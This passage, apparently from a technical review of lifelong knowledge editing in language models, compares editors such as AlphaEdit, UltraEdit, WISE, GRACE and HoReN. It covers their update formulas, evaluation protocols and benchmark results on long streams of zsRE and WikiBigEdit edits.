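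He and colleagues also used EasyEdit but got a very different result. They applied all of KnowEdit's zsRE edits to Llama-2-7B-Chat in sequence, had it generate answers freely, and used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge them. GRACE scored 49% for reliability and WISE 8%, whereas Yang and colleagues had found WISE ahead of GRACE. The two studies may have used different prompts, and GRACE's results depend heavily on the prompt. Yang and colleagues' stream results are therefore weak evidence about how well GRACE retains its edits. In both studies, WISE did poorly in free generation and GRACE hardly ever carried an edit over to a rewording (0.4% in He and colleagues' test).

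He and colleagues also tried a simple alternative that stores the new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. It scored 81% for reliability and 73% for generalization. They measured locality against the true answers. On that measure, the unedited model scored only 11%, GRACE 9% and the text store 16%.

### QAEdit still borrows from zsRE

QAEdit replaces zsRE's edit questions but takes its unrelated questions from zsRE, so it inherits the same easy locality test.

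After 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7b-chat, WISE has a locality of 1.000 on zsRE and 0.676 on QAEdit under the usual scoring (0.184 on QAEdit under the new scoring). Both benchmarks take their unrelated questions from the same pool, so the difference between them must come from the edits. zsRE's edit questions follow a few fixed patterns and look nothing like the unrelated questions, which are search queries from Natural Questions. Some of QAEdit's edit questions also come from Natural Questions, so WISE's router has less to distinguish them by. WISE's perfect locality on zsRE probably owes much to the difference in style between the edit questions and the unrelated ones.

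### Objections to the new protocol

The drop in scores depends heavily on how a study treats the text after the answer. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, also compared token matching with free generation on zsRE, but counted an answer as correct if the target appeared anywhere in the first 20 tokens. With edits to GPT-J in batches of 16, MEMIT's score fell only from 0.727 with token matching to 0.629 with free generation. The unedited model's score fell much further, from 0.278 to 0.066. MEMIT's gain over the unedited model therefore rose from 0.45 to 0.56, so token matching had understated the effect of the edits.

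Searching for the target text can count a wrong answer as correct. In one case from another data set, the target for where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked was "Rome". The model's output gave his workplace as the Italian Parliament but then mentioned that he was born in Rome, so the search counted it as correct. Such errors were more common in answers longer than about 30 tokens. Judge models also vary in how often they match human ratings. In a sample of 200 answers that people had also rated, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the human verdict on 90% of the zsRE answers, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 63%, and the plain text search on 88%.

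Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), some of whom built the editor UltraEdit, give the most direct reply from editor developers in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*. They accept that teacher forcing inflates scores, including their own, but they object that the judge is expensive and sensitive to the wording of its instructions, and that it may have to read up to 512 tokens of output when the target usually has fewer than five.

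Their zsRE results for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct support part of the complaint. RLEdit scores 93.6% with teacher forcing, 72.5% when its freely generated answer has to match the target exactly, and 58.9% with the judge. UltraEdit scores 89.9%, 58.5% and 56.6% on the same tests. The unedited model scores higher with the judge (34.0%) than with exact match (18.1%), presumably because the judge accepts correct answers in other words. The two free-generation tests can therefore differ by about 15 points in either direction, but both put the editors well below their teacher-forced scores.

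Gu and colleagues argue that even free generation is too lenient. They showed edited models the old and new answers side by side and asked them to choose. After 1,000 edits, the model edited with RLEdit picked the new answer 41.9% of the time and the one edited with UltraEdit 37.3%, compared with 33.7% for the unedited model. AlphaEdit, which restricts the weight changes it can make, reached 79.4%. The test is severe because the prompt includes the old answer, so an edit could work in ordinary use and still fail. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) negates either the edit or the test question, so a model that had learned the fact should rarely give the target answer. It concludes that most apparent success comes from shortcuts.

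Some developers have since adopted the stricter test. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) cites Yang and colleagues and uses free generation as a core measure of its own editor.

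## 2024 to 2026: AlphaEdit and streams of up to 50,000 edits

AlphaEdit, which first appeared in 2024, goes back to changing the model's own weights. Like MEMIT, it computes each weight change with a formula, but it allows only changes that should leave existing knowledge intact. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe this restriction as a single extra line of code in MEMIT.

### How AlphaEdit changes MEMIT's formula

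Both editors alter a weight matrix $W$ in several feed-forward layers and treat the matrix as a lookup table. The input vector, called the key $k$, represents the subject and relation in a question, such as the architect of Lahti Town Hall. The output vector, $v = Wk$, represents the answer.

For a group of new edits, let the columns of $K_1$ be their keys and the columns of $V_1$ the values that would produce the target answers. $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold the keys and values of facts the model should keep. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so researchers estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia. MEMIT looks for the weight change $\Delta$ with the smallest total squared error:

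$$\Delta = \arg\min_{\Delta} \lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0 \rVert^2 .$$

Since $WK_0 = V_0$, the second term is just $\lVert \Delta K_0 \rVert^2$. Let $R = V_1 - WK_1$ be the gap between the values the edits need and the values the model now gives. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(\Delta K_1 - R)K_1^T + \Delta K_0K_0^T = 0, \qquad \Delta = R K_1^T \left(K_0K_0^T + K_1K_1^T\right)^{-1}.$$

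This formula lets MEMIT fit new edits better by allowing some error on the preserved facts. Those errors can add up over a long stream of edits.

AlphaEdit avoids that trade-off by multiplying the change $\Delta$ by a projection matrix $P$, chosen so that $\Delta P K_0 = 0$. To find $P$, it computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the preserved keys point in the direction of its eigenvector. AlphaEdit keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$ and sets $P = \hat U \hat U^T$. It computes $P$ once, before the first edit.

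Take a matrix with a single row and one preserved key, $k_0 = (1, 0)$. Adding the change $[a \;\; b]$ to the row shifts the output for $k_0$ by $a$. In this case

$$K_0K_0^T = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad [a \;\; b]\,P = [0 \;\; b].$$

The projection deletes $a$, so the output for $k_0$ stays the same. An edit with the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ can still raise the output by 1, with $b = 1.25$. An edit with the key $(1, 0.1)$, which almost coincides with the preserved key, needs $b = 10$ for the same increase. Because only $b$ is free, a second edit has to change the number the first one set.

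In a real model, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so AlphaEdit keeps every direction with an eigenvalue of up to 0.01, which lets the preserved outputs move a little. If $D$ is the sum of all the weight changes so far, the squared shift over all the preserved facts is at most $0.01\,\lVert D \rVert^2$. This limit rises as edits accumulate and $D$ grows.

$P$ protects only the original facts. For earlier edits, whose keys form the columns of $K_p$, AlphaEdit adds a penalty:

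$$\Delta = \arg\min_{\Delta} \lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2 .$$

The middle term keeps the change small. Solving as before gives the change that AlphaEdit adds to $W$:

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_1^T P \left(K_pK_p^T P + K_1K_1^T P + I\right)^{-1}.$$

Earlier edits get weaker protection than the original facts, because the penalty only discourages changes that disturb them, while the projection blocks all changes in the directions it removes.

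### 2,000 zsRE edits in 20 steps

Fang, Jiang and colleagues drew 2,000 zsRE edits and applied them 100 at a time, so each model went through 20 rounds of weight changes. RECT, one of the editors they compared, uses regularization to limit side effects. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 (8B) | none | 36.99 | 36.34 | 31.89 |
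| | MEMIT | 34.62 | 31.28 | 18.49 |
| | RECT | 86.05 | 80.54 | 31.67 |
| | AlphaEdit | 94.47 | 91.13 | 32.55 |
| GPT-J (6B) | none | 26.32 | 25.79 | 27.42 |
| | MEMIT | 94.91 | 90.22 | 30.39 |
| | RECT | 96.38 | 91.21 | 27.79 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.79 | 96.00 | 28.29 |

Locality here is accuracy on the unrelated questions, so AlphaEdit's 32.55 is slightly better than the unedited model's score. LLaMA3 scored lower on all three measures after editing with MEMIT than before.

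On GPT-J, however, MEMIT did not collapse. AlphaEdit beat it by five or six points on the edits and their rewordings, but MEMIT had higher locality. This suggests that the older objective, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues call inherently flawed, does more harm in some models than in others.

The AlphaEdit paper also tested the edited LLaMA3 on six general language tasks, such as judging sentiment and grammar. With AlphaEdit, the model kept its original performance through 3,000 edits, whereas with the older editors its scores were falling towards zero after 2,000.

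### UltraEdit and lifelong normalization

UltraEdit also writes edits into the weights, but keeps no record of earlier edits. For each edit, it reads the vector at a chosen layer and a gradient that points towards the desired output, and a formula turns the two into a weight change. As the stream goes on, UltraEdit rescales these quantities by running statistics, a step known as lifelong normalization. In its usual form, normalization subtracts the mean $\mu_t$ of everything seen so far and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_t$:

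$$\hat g_t = \frac{g_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

If gradients become ten times larger as the model changes, the rescaled values stay about the same size.

*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that the recent editors that survive long streams all use this normalization step, and that they collapse immediately without it. Early edits can even help later ones succeed, presumably because they improve the running statistics. The paper proves that combining normalization with a least-squares fit that penalizes large changes keeps the size of the updates bounded, so no single edit can wreck the model. It also proves that the updates become increasingly close to orthogonal, so each new edit interferes less with earlier ones. AlphaEdit's projection and penalty are meant to achieve much the same separation between edits.

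The proof describes long-run behavior, so it does not rule out damage early on. Fang, Xie and Ran, who built the editor HoReN, tested UltraEdit on LLaMA-3.1-8B and found that its locality was down to 0.69 after only 100 zsRE edits. It then fell more slowly, to 0.54 after 1,000 edits and 0.42 after 10,000. *More Edits, More Stable* introduces an editor, StableEdit, that adds a warm-up stage before the stream begins.

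### How HoReN repairs GRACE's matching

HoReN, released in May 2026, keeps GRACE's codebook but matches questions to entries differently. GRACE compares vectors by distance, so two vectors that point the same way can fail to match because one is longer. HoReN scales every key and incoming vector to length 1 and compares only their directions. It accepts the best match if the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, exceeds a threshold (0.85 for LLaMA-3.1-8B).

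Before matching, HoReN moves the question's vector $q$ slightly towards the stored keys. The idea comes from Hopfield networks, a model of memory in which an imperfect input drifts towards the nearest stored pattern. With the keys as the rows of $K$, the step is

$$p = \text{softmax}(20\, qK^T), \qquad q \leftarrow \text{normalize}\big(0.9\,q + 0.1\,\text{normalize}(pK)\big).$$

The softmax weights the closest keys most. A reworded question close to one key moves towards it, while an unrelated question, about equally far from every key, hardly moves. HoReN takes only one step, because repeated steps would eventually pull every question towards a stored edit.

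Fang, Xie and Ran added the two changes one at a time and made 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B with each version. Generalization was 0.07 with plain GRACE matching, 0.33 with unit-length vectors and 0.93 with the Hopfield step as well. Reliability and locality stayed at 0.99 or above in all three cases. With the Hopfield step but without unit-length vectors, locality dropped to 0.07.

All of these versions built their keys by averaging over the last 60% of the question's tokens. GRACE normally uses only the last token, and Wang and colleagues had attributed its poor generalization to this in *WISE*. But GRACE scored only 0.07 with averaged keys, so relying on the last token can't be the main cause.

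The Hopfield step's contribution is harder to judge. If a rewording has a similarity of 0.82 to the right key and the step moves it straight towards that key, the similarity rises to about 0.852, just enough to pass the threshold. The step therefore works much like a slightly lower threshold. The comparison kept the threshold fixed, so it doesn't show whether lowering the threshold would have worked as well.

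### From 1,000 edits to 50,000

Fang, Xie and Ran then compared HoReN with other editors on longer zsRE streams, again on LLaMA-3.1-8B. Each cell gives reliability, generalization and locality, followed by their geometric mean in brackets. Locality here means agreement with the unedited model.

| Editor | 1,000 edits | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | .97 / .92 / .74 (.87) | .95 / .88 / .65 (.82) | .18 / .15 / .03 (.10) | .21 / .17 / .02 (.08) |
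| UltraEdit | .88 / .86 / .54 (.74) | .87 / .85 / .53 (.73) | .86 / .85 / .45 (.69) | .86 / .84 / .42 (.67) |
| WISE | .62 / .59 / .99 (.71) | .49 / .47 / .99 (.61) | .40 / .37 / .98 (.52) | .37 / .36 / .98 (.51) |
| GRACE | .99 / .05 / 1.00 (.37) | .99 / .05 / 1.00 (.37) | .99 / .05 / 1.00 (.37) | .99 / .06 / 1.00 (.38) |
| HoReN | .99 / .93 / .99 (.97) | .99 / .94 / .98 (.97) | .99 / .92 / .96 (.96) | .99 / .92 / .96 (.96) |

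AlphaEdit does well up to 2,000 edits but collapses by 5,000. UltraEdit keeps nearly all its edits but slowly loses locality. WISE ends up scoring close to an unedited Llama 3 model on the edits. Only HoReN continues to 50,000 edits, with a geometric mean of at least 0.93, although its locality falls to 0.89.

HoReN's developers ran this comparison themselves. For each model, they chose HoReN's threshold and the share of tokens to average, while they ran the other editors with their published settings. They let the model write freely but cut each answer at the target's length before scoring it.

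HoReN also uses more memory than AlphaEdit and answers queries more slowly. Its codebook grows by about 4 million numbers per 1,000 edits, or roughly 200 million at 50,000 edits, and the keys about double that. After 1,000 edits, a query took 100 milliseconds with HoReN and 30 with AlphaEdit.

### Why AlphaEdit collapses

The collapse itself is well supported. In *HiEdit*, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 8,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, one at a time. The edited model scored 16% on reliability and 15% on generalization, less than half the unedited model's scores.

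Fang, Xie and Ran blame the fixed projection. AlphaEdit computes it before the stream starts, so it can't include directions added by later edits. But AlphaEdit's formula has a separate term for earlier edits, $K_pK_p^T P$, which grows with every edit. Fang, Xie and Ran don't mention this term in their description of AlphaEdit. If their code also left it out, nothing would have protected the earlier edits, and their explanation would account for the fall in reliability.

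It would still not explain why locality fell from 0.65 to 0.03. The unrelated questions are not edits, so adding the edits' directions to the projection would not directly protect the model's answers to them.

A more likely cause is crowding, since all the edits have to share the directions that $P$ leaves free, as the two edits in the small example had to share $b$. As those directions fill up, a new edit needs a larger weight change or has to disturb older edits. Larger weight changes loosen the limit on how much preserved facts can change, and do more harm to knowledge that the Wikipedia sample missed. Locality fell steadily before the collapse, from 0.88 after 100 edits to 0.65 after 2,000, which is consistent with this explanation. Measuring the total weight change along the stream would test it directly.

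The projection itself seems to help. LOKI, a method by Eskandar and colleagues, uses a related idea but derives its projection from the weight matrix, so it needs no sample of preserved facts. Collecting AlphaEdit's statistics for an 8-billion-parameter Llama took the team about 56 hours on one A100 GPU. After 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LOKI scored 0.91 for reliability, 0.87 for generalization and 0.88 for locality. Without the projection, the scores were 0.83, 0.82 and 0.49.

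Like LOKI, HiEdit chooses which layers to change for each edit. It trains one network to pick the layers and another to compute the weight changes. After 8,000 edits, it had a reliability of 82% and a locality of 48%. Versions that picked layers at random had almost the same reliability (80% to 81%) but a locality of only 30% to 34%, so choosing the right layers mainly protects unrelated answers.

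### AlphaEdit when the model writes its own answers

*EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made 1,000 zsRE edits one at a time. It prompted the model to reason step by step before answering and used GPT-4.1 to judge the freely generated answers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scored 18.7% for reliability, 14.0% for generalization and 6.3% for locality, compared with 2.8%, 2.4% and 38.6% for the unedited model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it scored 15.9%, 11.5% and 6.8%.

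These figures are far below the 94% in *AlphaEdit*, which used different scoring and applied edits 100 at a time. Making edits one at a time can't explain the whole gap. Eskandar and colleagues also made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way, and AlphaEdit had a reliability of 0.76. Most of the difference probably comes from the prompt and the judge.

Some edits seem to be stored in the weights without showing up in the answers. After editing, Li and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers that reached the target. AlphaEdit's reliability rose from 18.7% to 50.4%. The same training raised an unedited model's reliability only from 2.8% to 5.2%, so AlphaEdit's gain did not come only from teaching the facts from scratch. The training did not restore locality, which ended at 5.4%.

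Their own editor, EtCon, combines this training with a more cautious form of fine-tuning. It reached 73.5% reliability, 63.1% generalization and 30.2% locality. However, the second stage revisits the edits after the stream has ended, so an operator who needs each correction to work immediately would not get the full benefit.

### Harder locality questions

zsRE's unrelated questions flatter AlphaEdit even under lenient scoring. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built WikiBigEdit from about 506,000 questions on facts that changed in Wikidata between February and July 2024. For each edit, they looked for a fact with a similar subject and relation but a different answer. If an edit changes the head of one ministry, for example, the locality question might ask who heads another.

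Fang, Xie and Ran tested AlphaEdit on zsRE and WikiBigEdit with LLaMA-3.1-8B. After 1,000 edits, its locality was 0.74 on zsRE and 0.19 on WikiBigEdit. The WikiBigEdit edits are also harder, with longer and less regular questions, and AlphaEdit's reliability was lower there (0.80 against 0.97). But the gap in locality is much larger than the gap in reliability, so the closeness of WikiBigEdit's locality questions to the edits probably accounts for a good part of it. AlphaEdit seems to protect distant facts much better than neighbouring ones.

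Thede and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, but they found that ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred WikiBigEdit edits and that WISE fell to the unedited model's accuracy within 10,000. Storing the new facts as text and retrieving them for each question worked far better. This method answered nearly all the edited questions and 79% of their rewordings across the full benchmark, and at most doubled the response time. Its accuracy on rewordings of older edits declined as the store grew, because more irrelevant facts competed with the right one.
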